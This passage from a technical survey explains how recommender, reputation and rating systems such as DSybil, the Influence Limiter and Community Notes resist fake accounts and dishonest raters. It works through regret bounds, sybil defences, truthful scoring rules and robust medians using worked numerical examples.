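according to *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (2022). A member learning alone would have S in place of the first bracket. With 100 options, 50 honest members and five malicious ones, the bracket is 7 instead of 100. But βN is the number of malicious members, not their share. In a marketplace with 1,000 dishonest accounts and 100 sellers, the bound would be ten times worse than for learning alone.

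The same 2022 paper adapts the idea to larger groups in which members communicate only with their neighbours in a network. Its algorithm replaces βN with the number of malicious neighbours, so the bracket is about 1 for a user with one malicious contact, however many malicious accounts there are elsewhere. This result applies to long-term regret and depends heavily on the algorithm. The paper proves that the best earlier method can fail almost completely on a line-shaped network, for a time doubly exponential in the numbers of options and honest members.

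Another approach is to compare neighbours' reports and discard the extremes. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) shows that cooperation lowers the team's total regret if every member has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, where f is the maximum number of malicious members. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025) allows any share of malicious neighbours below one half. At the end of each period, an honest member collects its neighbours' average rewards for each option, removes the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. If a share β of neighbours is malicious, removing that share from each end ensures that every remaining value is no more extreme than some honest neighbour's.

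When all the worse options trail the best by Δ, the main term of their regret bound for each honest member is of order

S(log T)² / ((1 − 2β)vΔ),

where v is roughly the number of neighbours. The regret falls almost in proportion to the number of neighbours, whereas Hu and colleagues say that the closest earlier method improved on learning alone only by a constant factor. The square on the logarithm takes back much of the gain. With 100 neighbours, 10% of them malicious, and a million rounds, the bound is about a sixth of the bound for learning alone. With 40% malicious it is about two thirds, and with 45% it is higher than for learning alone.

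The algorithm also needs an upper limit on β as an input, and it relies on every member having the same average reward from each option. The second requirement is reasonable for sensors monitoring the same radio channels, but shoppers differ more. A marketplace also rarely knows what share of its reviewers is dishonest.

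## Deciding which sellers, items or people to deal with

A buyer who knows which seller is best still has to decide whether each of the others is good enough to deal with. People face the same decision about a film or a stranger offering a lift. Christiano's dissertation treats this as a separate problem from finding the best option, one in which the service has to learn about every seller or person.

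### A yes-or-no decision in every round

In each round, a user meets a resource, such as a seller, a hotel or a film, and the service decides whether they should interact. If they do, the user reports a loss between −1 and 1, where a negative loss is a gain. If they don't, the loss is 0 and nobody learns how the interaction would have gone.

The benchmark is the total loss honest users would have had if they had agreed in advance on the best set of resources and dealt only with those. Suppose that dealing with a seller at every encounter would have given honest buyers a total loss of −40 for seller A, −5 for seller B and 30 for seller C. The best set is A and B, with a total loss of −45. Accepting every seller would give −15, and refusing them all would give 0.

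Losses can change from round to round, so a seller can cheat some customers or get worse over time, but the benchmark set is fixed. If a seller gives honest buyers a gain of 0.5 in each of the first 600 rounds and a loss of 0.5 in each of the next 400, the total loss is −100, a net gain of 100. The seller therefore still belongs in the best set, although buyers who left after the first 600 rounds would have gained 300.

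A loss of 0 has to mean that the user is indifferent. In the 2014 paper, Christiano's example is that watching a good film should count as a loss if the user would otherwise have watched a great one. The service only filters deals, so somebody also has to propose them. Christiano calls the model very inappropriate for some settings, such as choosing among hundreds of merchants who sell the same item.

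In return, the barrier from the previous section mostly disappears. Each round has only two options, so extra sellers add to what the service has to learn but don't multiply it.

### Why a low total loss is not enough

A natural approach is to label every user and every seller "in" or "out", allow a deal when both are in, and look for the labelling with the lowest total loss. The semidefinite method described earlier makes the search feasible. But suppose these are the total losses that each group would report from dealing with each seller:

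| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest buyers | −50 | 50 |
| Paid accounts | 100 | −200 |

A labelling that admits only the paid accounts and seller B gives the lowest possible total, −200. It shuts honest buyers out of the market, so they miss a gain of 50 from seller A. A learner that matched this total would have no regret in the usual sense, even though no honest buyer would benefit.

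Christiano reports in the 2014 paper that he tried to solve this with a richer set of policies but couldn't get a guarantee for every group.

### Labellings as proposed changes

His solution is to treat a labelling as a proposal to change the current policy. It has three rules:

- If the user and the resource are both in, they should always interact.
- If the user is in and the resource is out, they should never interact.
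- If the user is out, the current policy stays as it is.

A proposal therefore affects only the users it labels "in". In the table above, the proposal for honest buyers and seller A is judged only on honest buyers' reports, no matter how large the numbers from the paid accounts are.

The learner spreads probability over many labellings. For the user and resource in the current round, let J (for "join") be the probability that both are in, and let C (for "cut") be the probability that the user is in and the resource is out. If the current policy is to interact with probability q, applying a randomly chosen proposal changes that probability to

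J + (1 − J − C)q.

The service plays the policy that this leaves unaltered. Setting the expression equal to q gives (J + C)q = J, so

q* = J/(J + C).

With J = 0.3 and C = 0.1, q* is 0.75. Applying the proposals to this policy leaves it unchanged, since 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. Applying them to a policy of 0.5 would give 0.6.

After an interaction with loss ℓ, the learner gives each proposal a penalty based on the difference it would have made. A join would have raised the probability from q to 1, so its penalty is (1 − q)ℓ. A cut would have lowered it to 0, so its penalty is −qℓ. If q = 0.75 and the user reports a loss of 0.4, each labelling that proposes a join gets a penalty of 0.1 and each that proposes a cut gets −0.3, which makes cuts more likely in similar cases. In this example the learner gives joins a total probability of 0.3 and cuts 0.1, so the average penalty is 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1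 × 0.3 = 0. At the fixed point, the average is zero whatever the loss.

In the proof, the learner's own proposals have a total charge of zero, and its regret theorem implies that no fixed labelling can have a total far below that. The labelling in which the honest users and their best set of resources are "in" has a total charge equal to the benchmark minus the honest users' actual loss, which is the negative of their regret. Their regret therefore can't exceed the learner's regret bound. The argument works for any group, so the bound holds for every group at once.

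When both parties are people, each needs this protection. Christiano therefore labels outsiders 0 and members either −1 or 1. A member labelled −1 refuses outsiders when the member is the first party in a meeting, and a member labelled 1 refuses them when the member is the second. J is the probability that neither label is 0, and C is the probability that the pair of labels is (−1, 0) or (0, 1). The dissertation misprints the rule for (−1, 0), but its formula for C makes the meaning clear.

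The 2014 version reached the fixed point gradually. It kept a table of interaction probabilities, one for every pair, which all started at 1 and moved a little towards J/(J + C) in each round. The proof required these small steps. The dissertation's version calculates the fixed point directly, which gives a much shorter proof but a bound of the same order.

### How quickly the service learns

The service learns nothing from deals it declines, so it replaces q with (1 − η)q + η, which is never below η. It divides each reported loss by this probability to keep its estimates right on average, as in the previous section. The bound is

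honest-user regret ≤ O(ηT + N/η²),

where N now counts users and resources together. The ηT term covers both the extra deals and the noise in the estimates, and N/η² is the cost of finding the right labelling. With η near (N/T)^(1/3), the bound is of order N^(1/3)T^(2/3).

Christiano also proves that regret of order √(NT) is unavoidable. Suppose one buyer deals with 100 sellers in turn, 100 times each, and a fair coin makes every loss 1 or −1. The buyer's expected loss is 0 whatever the service does. But about half of the sellers will have a total loss below zero by luck, typically by about 8, so dealing only with those sellers would have gained about 400 over the 10,000 rounds. The service therefore has an average regret of about 0.04 even though nobody lies.

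The next table compares the two bounds, leaving out constants and assuming that users far outnumber resources.

| Decisions per user | Algorithm's average excess loss | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

After 1,000 decisions per user, η is also about 0.1, so the service goes ahead with at least a tenth of proposed deals, even with sellers it has strong reason to distrust.

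The gap between the bounds seems to come from limited computing power, not missing information. Running the bandit algorithm from the previous section with one expert for every possible set of resources can reach order √(NT), because there are only two options per round and the logarithm of the number of experts is proportional to the number of resources. But this method is slow because 1,000 resources would need about 10³⁰⁰ experts.

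The fast method does worse because its bound depends on the largest possible loss estimate, which is very large when deals are rare. Forcing extra deals limits the estimates but adds ηT to the regret. Christiano lists finding an efficient learner without this weakness as an open problem. The improved analysis by Awasthi and colleagues doesn't provide one, since it concerns how regret grows with the number of labels, and there are only three here.

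These averages are over everyone's decisions, including those of dishonest users. The abstract of Christiano's 2016 version says that the system works with "a supermajority of malicious users" and converges after a constant number of interactions per user. That number doesn't depend on community size, but it can be very large. If 90% of users are dishonest, the average regret per honest decision is ten times the figure in the table, so getting it down to 0.1 takes about a million decisions per user. Dishonest users can also inflate T, the total number of rounds, by dealing with each other. If they raise it tenfold, the bound for honest users becomes 4.6 times as large.

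Here, unlike in the previous section, Christiano proves that links between users help. The term N falls to N(α_E + (log d)/d), as it did with full feedback. With 100 links each and 1% crossing, the service needs about 56 decisions per user instead of 1,000 to reach an average of 0.1. In a marketplace, this result also requires links to and from the sellers, because they are among the N items being labelled.

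The algorithm also assumes that each report arrives before the next decision. If a busy site has many deals under way at once, the 2014 protocol's regret is at least proportional to their number. Christiano suspects that a better protocol would reduce this to a logarithmic factor.

### Favours that nobody can verify

In the 2014 paper's main example, chance picks two people each round, Alice and Bob, and Alice can do Bob a favour that nobody can verify, at a loss of 1 to herself. Suppose the favour is worth 0 or 3 to Bob with equal probability. Each favour then creates an average surplus of 0.5, so everyone gains if everyone helps, but a person who accepts favours and never returns them gains even more.

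Alice and Bob get different payoffs from the favour, so the service can't judge it by a single loss. If they can exchange money, Bob can easily fix this by paying Alice enough to split the surplus. Without money, Christiano gives everyone an internal balance that rises when they help others and falls when others help them.

With an ordinary currency, honest people who run out have to stop receiving favours, and manipulators can cause this by hoarding. Christiano instead equalises each person's payoff plus a multiple of the change in the logarithm of their balance. A balance can then never reach zero, because each unit counts for more as the balance shrinks. The favour's value to the service becomes an average of the two people's payoffs, weighted by their balances.

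If Alice and Bob have equal balances, the favour is worth (−1 + 1.5)/2, or 0.25. If Bob has taken so many favours that his balance is a quarter of Alice's, it is worth −0.5, and the service learns to stop arranging favours for him. The favour breaks even when Bob's balance is two thirds of Alice's. Honest people's balances also drift, but this does little harm to the group's total payoff as long as any two honest people have equal chances to help each other.

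Some condition like this is unavoidable. If only Alice ever has the chance to help, the guarantee for the group of Alice and Bob requires her to help, but the guarantee for Alice alone requires her to refuse.

After k opportunities to help per person, Christiano's protocol gives each honest person an average payoff of at least

(1 − β)εk − O(ρk^(2/3)/(1 − β)),

where ε is the average surplus from a favour, ρ is its value when it succeeds, and β is the dishonest share. The first term is what honest people would gain if they knew each other from the start. Leaving out constants, the guarantee in the example becomes positive after about 216 opportunities if everyone is honest, and after about 14,000 if half are. With regret of order √(NT), the second figure would fall to about 580. Christiano's own estimate is similar: a better bound, together with counting only honest users' interactions, could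 reduce the requirement from tens of thousands of interactions per user to hundreds.

So strangers can sustain cooperation without proof that any particular favour took place, as long as they have enough reports to see who leaves others worse off on average. With the current bound, though, few real communities would have enough interactions for the guarantee to be meaningful.

Under this protocol, a person can gain by slightly understating their benefit, because they then pay less for each favour. Larger lies backfire because the service stops pairing the liar with others. Christiano traces the problem to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that no bargaining scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade between two people with private valuations if each can lie for advantage and nobody subsidises the deal. His guarantee would require such a scheme, so he assumes instead that some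 people are honest.

### When tastes are stable and shared

Learning can be much faster if tastes don't change. *Tell Me Who I Am* (Alon, Awerbuch and colleagues, 2008; first presented in 2006) assumes that each user has a fixed like or dislike for every item. Users find out whether they like an item only by trying it, and they post the results on a public board. The aim is for each user to learn nearly all of their own tastes after trying only a few items.

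In the simplest case, a share γ of the users have identical tastes. The method randomly splits the users and the items into halves, and each half of the users works out its opinions of one half of the items, splitting again as needed. Each user then takes every list of opinions posted by at least a share γ/2 of the other half, and narrows these down to one by trying items on which they disagree.

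If γ is 10%, each list needs the support of 5% of the other half, so there can be at most 20 such lists, including any false ones that liars post. Every try eliminates at least one list, and a false list wastes at most one of an honest user's tries. With 10,000 users and 10,000 items, a user needs about 92 tries in all, leaving out constants.

Real groups rarely agree on everything. If any two members of the group disagree on at most D items, Alon and colleagues prove that each member ends up with at most order D/γ errors. When there are as many items as users, this takes order (log N)^(7/2)/γ² tries. For the same 10,000 users and a group of 10%, that is about 237,000 tries, far more than the 10,000 needed to try every item. The result is impressive for very large populations, but for most sites the guarantee is of little use unless the group's tastes are almost identical.

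Christiano counts this work among the systems that protect every group from manipulation, but objects that it only works if many users share the same unchanging tastes and users are free to choose what they try. Advertising meets these conditions fairly well, since the service picks the advert and a click reveals the response. A marketplace meets them badly, because one good purchase doesn't prove that a seller is good. In the favours game, a single try reveals almost nothing.

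*Collaborative Scoring with Dishonest Participants*, by Gilbert and Malakouti Rad, addresses malicious users in a similar setting. Each participant evaluates some of the items, and the protocol predicts that person's opinions of the rest. Malicious participants reduce accuracy by at most a constant factor, but accuracy still depends on how closely the participants' tastes match.

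## Giving raters influence only as they earn it

In Christiano's basic algorithm, each expert starts with a 50% chance of advising a new user, and the weak filter starts by trusting everyone. Someone who opens thousands of accounts collects this initial trust thousands of times. Earlier research on recommender systems had tried starting each new account with almost no influence and increasing it only if the account's ratings turned out to help.

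### The Influence Limiter

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami published the best-known version, the Influence Limiter, in 2007. It protects one user at a time, called the target (Resnick and Sami, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, 2008). Ratings of an item arrive one at a time, and each one changes the system's prediction of how much the target will like the item. When the target later rates it, the system can check whether each change made the prediction more accurate. The idea comes from prediction markets, where a trader profits by moving the price in the right direction.

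Each rater has a balance of influence, R, with that target. If prediction errors run from 0 to 1, we can write the rule in three steps.

1. The rater's weight, w, is R or 1, whichever is smaller.
2. Suppose the prediction is q, and the recommender would change it to q* if it took the new rating at face value. The limiter goes only a share w of the way, to (1 − w)q + wq*.
3. Once the target has rated the item, R changes by w × (error of q − error of q*). It rises if q* was the better prediction and falls if q* was worse.

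With squared error, moving the prediction part of the way toward what a rater suggests never does more harm than the rule deducts from the rater's balance, R. A rater can lose at most w on one item, and w never exceeds R, so the balance can't become negative. The harm a rater does over time therefore can't exceed their past help plus their starting balance.

If everyone starts with a balance of c/n, then n fake accounts can together do net damage of at most c, where one unit of damage is one prediction turned from perfect to completely wrong. Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities can't cause more than c of immediate damage across all items. The guarantee requires some mild technical assumptions about the attack, but none about how many raters are honest.

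### What honest newcomers lose

Let c = 1 and n = 1,000, so everyone starts with a balance of 0.001. Suppose the prediction is 0.5, an honest newcomer's rating would change it to 0.9 at full weight, and the target then likes the item, which counts as 1. At full weight, the rating would have cut the squared error by 0.24, from 0.25 to 0.01, so the newcomer's balance grows by 24%.

| Good ratings so far | Influence |
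|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.03 |
| 24 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 0.98 |

A newcomer needs about 32 good ratings to reach full influence, because ln(1,000)/ln(1.24) is 32.1. Protecting against a million fake accounts would double this to 64. Over the first 32 ratings, the newcomer reduces the total squared error by only 1.3, while a fully trusted rater would have reduced it by 7.7.

Resnick and Sami prove that the total information lost from any one rater is at most of order log(n/c). The loss stops once the rater has full influence on a target, but the rater starts again with every other target unless the system treats a group of users as one target and gives them all the same recommendations. They leave open how to combine evidence from several targets safely.

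They also proved in 2008 that this loss is unavoidable. In the worst case, any (n, c)-robust system has to discard information of order log(n/c) from every genuine rater. The attack in the proof uses accounts that rate at random. If 1,000 accounts guess whether the target will like each item, about one will be right ten times in a row, and among a million accounts, about one will be right 20 times in a row. A system that fully trusted anyone with such a record would sometimes trust a random guesser, so a robust system also has to limit the influence of honest raters with the same record.

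If an attacker can create unlimited fake accounts (sybils), some of them will match any honest user's record by luck. A robust system would then have to ignore everyone, so no useful recommender can withstand unlimited sybils.

### Credit for help that nobody needed

The limiter measures only the immediate effect of each rating. A false rating can also change how the recommender interprets later ones, and the limiter then attributes the resulting errors to the honest people who gave those later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a bigger threat in recommender systems than in markets, because an attacker who knows the recommendation formula can work out the effect in advance.

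*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) points out another weakness. If an item is sure to attract many honest ratings, fake accounts can rate it first. They then get credit for improving the prediction, although honest raters would soon have improved it just as much. The fake accounts can use this credit to do damage elsewhere. The limiter counts their help and harm as cancelling out, but users end up worse off than if the accounts had never existed. This seems a serious gap in the guarantee, since it is often easy to predict which items will be popular.

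### DSybil and heavy voters

Yu and colleagues designed DSybil for sites like Digg, where people voted for news stories they found interesting. It treats every item as either good or bad for a given user, Alice, and counts only votes in favour. Every account starts with zero trust from Alice, and the system then works as follows.

- If the people who voted for some item have enough combined trust to pass a threshold, DSybil recommends that item. Otherwise it picks one at random.
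- If a random pick turns out to be good, voters for it who had zero trust share a small fixed amount. The trust of everyone who voted for it then doubles.
- If a recommended item turns out to be bad, the trust of everyone who voted for it halves.
- If an item that passed the threshold turns out to be good, nobody's trust changes.

The last rule stops accounts from gaining trust by voting for items that already have enough support. Yu and colleagues show that without it, all the fake accounts could become fully trusted after a few rounds, and each could then cause a bad recommendation. But the rule also lets attackers limit how much trust honest voters gain, by adding trusted votes to good items until those items pass the threshold.

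The guarantee relies on a few honest people who vote a lot. Let G be the smallest number of people with Alice's tastes who, between them, have voted for a share f of the good items. If at least a share p of the available items is good, and no item gets more than V fake votes or W honest ones, the expected number of bad recommendations is at most

(1 + 2p)/(pf) × G × log₂(4(V + W)),

with the logarithm rounded up. The trust of each of these G voters can double only about log₂(4(V + W)) times before their vote alone is enough for a recommendation. A random pick is one of their good items with probability at least pf, so DSybil soon needs few random picks. Fake accounts can gain trust only from random picks, and they lose it when Alice gets a bad item they voted for.

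In regret terms, Alice is a learner and every other account is one of her experts. Fake accounts are bad experts, and the harm they do grows only with the logarithm of their number. Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than order G log V. They also show that how often honest people vote matters far more than how many of them there are. If everyone votes twice as often, G roughly halves, whereas doubling the number of voters only slightly reduces the logarithm.

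The drawback is that Alice has to learn for herself whom to trust. Suppose a single voter covers 60% of the good items, half of all items are good, and each item gets at most 1,000 fake votes and 100 honest ones. The bound on bad recommendations is then 87. That may be acceptable to someone who reads 20 news stories a day, but it is useless to someone who buys ten things a year.

Yu and colleagues checked their assumption on a year of Digg data, with 44.7 million votes by about 497,000 users on 36,000 stories. Even if only 1% of users shared Alice's tastes, fewer than five of them would together have voted on 60% of the stories. If everyone had voted equally often, covering that many stories would have taken at least 240 users.

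They then calculated the worst case for an Alice who reads 20 stories a day, choosing from equal numbers of good and bad ones.

| Situation | Bad recommendations |
|---|---|
| No attack | 1.3% |
| Up to 1,000 fake votes per story | under 6% |
| Up to 10 billion fake votes per story | about 12% |
| The same, but the attack starts after Alice's first day | about 6% |
| The same, but the attack starts after a month | about 4% |

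An average story had 1,239 honest votes, so these are strong results. But only the first row comes from a simulation. The others are upper bounds based on real voting patterns, and the simulated attacks did less harm. Yu and colleagues also picked Alice's like-minded voters at random and added the bad stories themselves. If people with similar tastes tend to vote for the same few stories, it would take more of these voters to cover 60% of the good stories, and the bounds would be higher.

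DSybil can handle an unlimited number of fake accounts over time without contradicting Resnick and Sami's impossibility result, because the number of fake votes per item is capped. When a random pick is good, its new voters share a fixed amount of trust, so an honest voter among a billion fakes gets about a billionth of it and needs around 30 doublings to become influential. Without a cap, honest voters might never gain enough trust to matter, as the impossibility result implies.

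To enforce the cap, DSybil waits until an item has, say, a billion votes, then makes every voting account solve a computational puzzle each week. If each puzzle takes a minute, an attacker needs about a million hijacked computers to cast ten billion votes on one story. A single puzzle at registration wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could accumulate accounts over several years.

### Entry fees

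Instead of requiring a weekly puzzle, a site could charge a fee. Suppose making one prediction completely wrong is worth $10 to an attacker. If new accounts start with an influence of 0.001, each can do net damage worth at most one cent to one target, by the limiter's measure. A fee above one cent therefore makes the attack unprofitable, no matter how many accounts the attacker opens. A fee of just over $1 would let the site raise the starting influence to 0.1, and an honest newcomer would then need 11 good ratings instead of 32.

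This calculation is too optimistic for a large site, because an account has a separate balance with every target. With 100,000 targets, one account with a starting influence of 0.001 could do up to 100 units of damage, worth $1,000. The guarantee would hold only if the site charged more than $1,000 per account, which users would not pay to rate films.

Even a small fee could drive away honest raters before it deters attackers, because honest raters usually gain little from rating. Yu and colleagues object that charging for each identity can undermine what makes online recommendation systems popular. A fee also fails if someone else pays it, as the Amazon sellers did when they refunded their recruited reviewers.

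However, free accounts undermine most other defences. A limit of ten ratings a day, for example, has little effect on someone who can open another account whenever they reach it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* lists this among its design constraints, and cites work on the social cost of cheap pseudonyms by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, who showed that if people can freely change their names, a community has to distrust newcomers, which wastes what the honest ones could contribute. A community can avoid this if pseudonyms are free but can't be replaced. Cryptography can provide such pseudonyms without revealing their owners, but someone still has to make sure that each person gets only one.

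Another option is a deposit that raters lose if they turn out to be wrong. This is useful only if the site eventually finds out who was right. The same 2026 paper proposes that reviewers of scientific papers stake some of their reputation on each assessment, but in its simulations the system could rarely settle whether criticism was right, because the necessary evidence was seldom available.

### When honesty maximises influence

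Resnick and Sami argue that a rater who wants as much influence as possible would rate honestly under their limiter. Whether this is true of a system depends on how it measures errors. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, the expected loss is 0.42 for an honest forecast and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. With squared error, the expected losses are 0.21 and 0.30, so the honest forecast is best. A loss that always makes the honest forecast best is called strictly proper.

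Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, studied experts who want to maximise the weight an algorithm gives them. With squared error, multiplying each weight by (1 − η × loss) makes honesty their best strategy, because honest reports minimise expected loss and so maximise expected weight. But if the designer wants a low absolute error, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no algorithm can make average regret vanish when the experts are selfish, although multiplicative weights does so when they are honest.

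An expert may care less about its weight than about its chance of being followed, which also depends on the other experts' weights. Suppose two experts have equal weights, η is ½ and the system uses squared error. Expert A believes there is a 70% chance of rain and knows that B will forecast 0%. A's accuracy affects its chance of being followed more if it stays dry, because B then keeps its full weight, than if it rains and B loses half. A therefore has the best chance of being followed in the next round if it forecasts about 64% instead of 70%.

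Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, solved this problem with a wagering mechanism. In effect, every expert bets part of its influence, and those who do better than average take influence from those who do worse. An expert with influence π and loss ℓ ends the round with

π × (1 + η × (average loss − ℓ)),

where the average gives more weight to influential experts. Total influence stays constant, so there is no need to rescale it, and rescaling is what rewarded A for shading its forecast. On forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, algorithms of this kind had regret comparable to that of standard ones.

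The proof assumes that experts care only about the next round. An expert who plans further ahead may still lie, because influence compounds. Under the wagering rule, an expert who already has nearly all the influence can gain little more by being right. An expert who expects to do well later may therefore give a cautious forecast now to avoid a large swing in influence.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first solution for experts who plan ahead. Before each decision, the mechanism holds a separate lottery for every past round. Each lottery picks one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × its loss in that round. The mechanism then follows the expert with the fewest points, breaking ties at random. Each forecast affects only the chance of a single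 point, and having fewer points always helps, so an expert can do no better than minimise its expected loss in every round. Honesty is therefore best no matter which future round the expert cares about, provided it believes the rounds are unrelated.

The mechanism's regret is of order √(TM) log T, compared with √(T log M) for ordinary multiplicative weights. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the first is about 1,000 before multiplying by log T, and the second is about 215. Komiyama and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that truthfulness makes regret of order √(TM) unavoidable. Under bandit feedback, the regret is of order T^(2/3)M^(1/3) log T.

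All this work assumes that experts want influence for its own sake. A seller who rates his own product wants buyers to see it recommended, and is willing to give up some influence for that. A scoring rule can make him honest only if he values the influence he would lose more than the sale.

### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Forecasts can eventually be checked against the weather, but many reviews describe experiences that nobody else can check. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) builds on earlier work on paying each reviewer according to how well their report matches someone else's.

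In their example, Alice hires a plumber. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of clients and bad ones 15%, and Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that hers is good. If he does good work, she now expects another client to be satisfied with probability 87%. If he does bad work, this falls to 39%. The site pays her $1.54 for a positive report that matches another client's and $2.62 for a negative one that matches. Assuming the other client is honest, Alice's expected payments are:

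| What Alice experienced | Positive report | Negative report |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Honesty earns her $1 more in both cases. The higher price for negative reports makes up for their rarity.

But if all the clients agree to report bad work regardless of what happened, each gets $2.62, while honest clients average about $1.41. Jurca and Faltings address this by comparing each report with at least four others and paying most when all but one of them match. Perfect agreement then pays less than the slightly mixed reports a good plumber would really get. This can make honesty more profitable than collusion, but not if one person controls all the accounts, a case Jurca and Faltings treat as clearly impossible to solve.

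These payments would be a weak defence against sellers who buy reviews, because a site would have to raise its payments until honest reviews paid more than the bribe. The method also assumes that quality is the same for every buyer apart from random variation, so it doesn't cover a plumber who works harder for clients who are likely to review him.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, faces most of these problems at once. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have started similar programmes. Nobody can settle which notes are helpful, so the system has to evaluate both notes and raters from the ratings alone.

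Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe how the scoring works. The algorithm models each rating as

overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's lean × note's lean) + noise.

The leans are positions on a single political scale, which the algorithm infers from who agrees with whom. Suppose that 75 raters have a lean of +1, 25 have a lean of −1, and the overall average rating is 0.5. The larger group gives one note a 1 and the smaller group gives it a 0. Its average is 0.75, but giving the note a lean of 0.5 explains every rating, so its quality score is 0. Another note averages 0.7 in both groups. Lean can't explain why both groups rate it 0.2 above the overall average, so its quality score is 0.2. The second note ranks higher despite its lower average.

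After removing the effects of leniency and politics, the algorithm roughly averages what is left of the ratings, weighting every rater equally. It also treats new raters as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes to show otherwise, and neutral raters affect a note's quality score the most. A new account is therefore influential from the start, the opposite of how the Influence Limiter treats newcomers. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even a small minority of bad raters can suppress helpful notes.

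Their proposal adds a number for each rater, called quality sensitivity. It measures how closely the rater's ratings follow the notes' estimated quality, after the algorithm adjusts for the rater's leniency and politics. The higher the number, the more the rater's ratings count. The algorithm estimates all these quantities together and pulls each rater's number towards 1, which is the weight everyone has now.

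Giving more weight to raters whose behaviour is predictable would reward the wrong people, because strong partisans and people who rate every note as helpful are both very predictable.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings of political notes from the six months before the 2024 US election. It gives the lowest 1% of raters less than half of their current weight and the top 1% at least 1.45 times theirs. The sensitivity estimates are reliable only for active raters. When each person's ratings were split in half and sensitivity was estimated separately from each half, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but 0.33 for those with 20 to 50.

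The new method needs 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, which matters because notes often appear only after a false post has spread. Accuracy here means agreement with the method's own later scores, so the test wouldn't reveal a method that quickly settles on a wrong answer. Goyal and colleagues therefore also used artificial data with known note quality. With 30% bad raters, the new method's error was about a quarter lower than the current method's.

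The researchers simulated a coordinated attack with 100 groups of 10 to 80 established raters with similar politics. Each group gave the lowest rating to well-regarded notes from the other side. The new method reduced the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%, depending on group size. This helps, but most of the damage remains, probably because the attackers had good records from their earlier ratings.

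Goyal and colleagues warn that attackers could do this deliberately, by rating many notes honestly and then using their reputation against a few targets. They would lose little of that reputation. Suppose a rater has given 500 ratings that perfectly follow the notes' quality, then gives ten that are exactly reversed. If all the notes are equally far from average, the rater's sensitivity falls only from 1 to about 0.96. The ten false ratings count almost in full, and the rater can soon repeat the attack.

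Sensitivity is a kind of average, so a long honest record reduces the effect of a few lies. The Influence Limiter instead deducts the damage of each lie from the rater's balance, and a rater who has used up that balance has to earn more before regaining influence. Community Notes can't simply copy this rule, because the limiter checks every rating against what the target later reports, and a note has no target. The only standard available is the estimated quality of the notes, and Goyal and colleagues point out that a coordinated group can shift that estimate too.

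They suggest giving more weight to recent behaviour, which would make a good reputation harder to exploit. They also mention pulling each rater's sensitivity towards 0 instead of 1, so that newcomers must earn their influence. New notes would then take longer to get a reliable score, which matters because false posts can reach millions of people within hours.

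## Robust averages, and what can be done when most raters are dishonest

A site with no history of its raters' past ratings can't let them earn influence, but it still has to combine their scores. If nine honest people give a new film 7 and two paid accounts give it 0, the mean falls to 5.7. The median, the middle score when the scores are in order, stays at 7.

### How many fake scores it takes

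The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of the scores that an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa, 2026) explains that the mean of n scores has a breakdown point of 1/n, because one sufficiently extreme score can move the mean anywhere. On a scale from 0 to 10, though, one changed score can move the mean by at most 10/n. The median has a breakdown point of about one half. No rule can have a higher breakdown point if adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the result.

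Smaller attacks can still shift the median when honest people disagree. If 10% of the scores are fake zeros, the overall median is at the 44th percentile of the honest scores. With 20% fakes it is at the 38th percentile, and with 40% at the 17th. The same attack therefore moves the median much less for a film that everyone finds decent than for one that divides its audience.

The median also discards information that buyers need. If one seller fails to deliver 2% of orders and another fails to deliver 40%, the median outcome for both is a successful delivery. A marketplace trying to keep average losses low, which is what regret measures, can't simply replace the mean with the median.

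For more complicated systems, researchers often have to find the breaking point by simulation. Community Notes is one such system, and *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that nobody has formally characterised what its kind of algorithm guarantees. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a coordinated group that made up about 20% of raters could suppress every note it targeted without affecting other notes. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes an attack in which a group fakes the agreement between opposing camps that the algorithm looks for. This attack targets the core algorithm, and X has added separate defences against coordinated rating.

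### Exaggeration

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can bring the result closer to what they want by misreporting. The mean is not strategyproof, because someone who thinks a film deserves 8, when the mean is 7, can raise the mean further by reporting 10. If the median is 7, reporting 10 instead of 8 doesn't change it, because both scores are above the median. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof in one dimension, even against groups that coordinate.

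An even number of raters creates a small problem, because sites usually take the midpoint of the two middle scores. If one rater wants 0 and another wants 1, the midpoint is 0.5, and the first rater can get 0 by reporting −1. Moulin's solution amounts to adding a fictitious rater with a fixed score.
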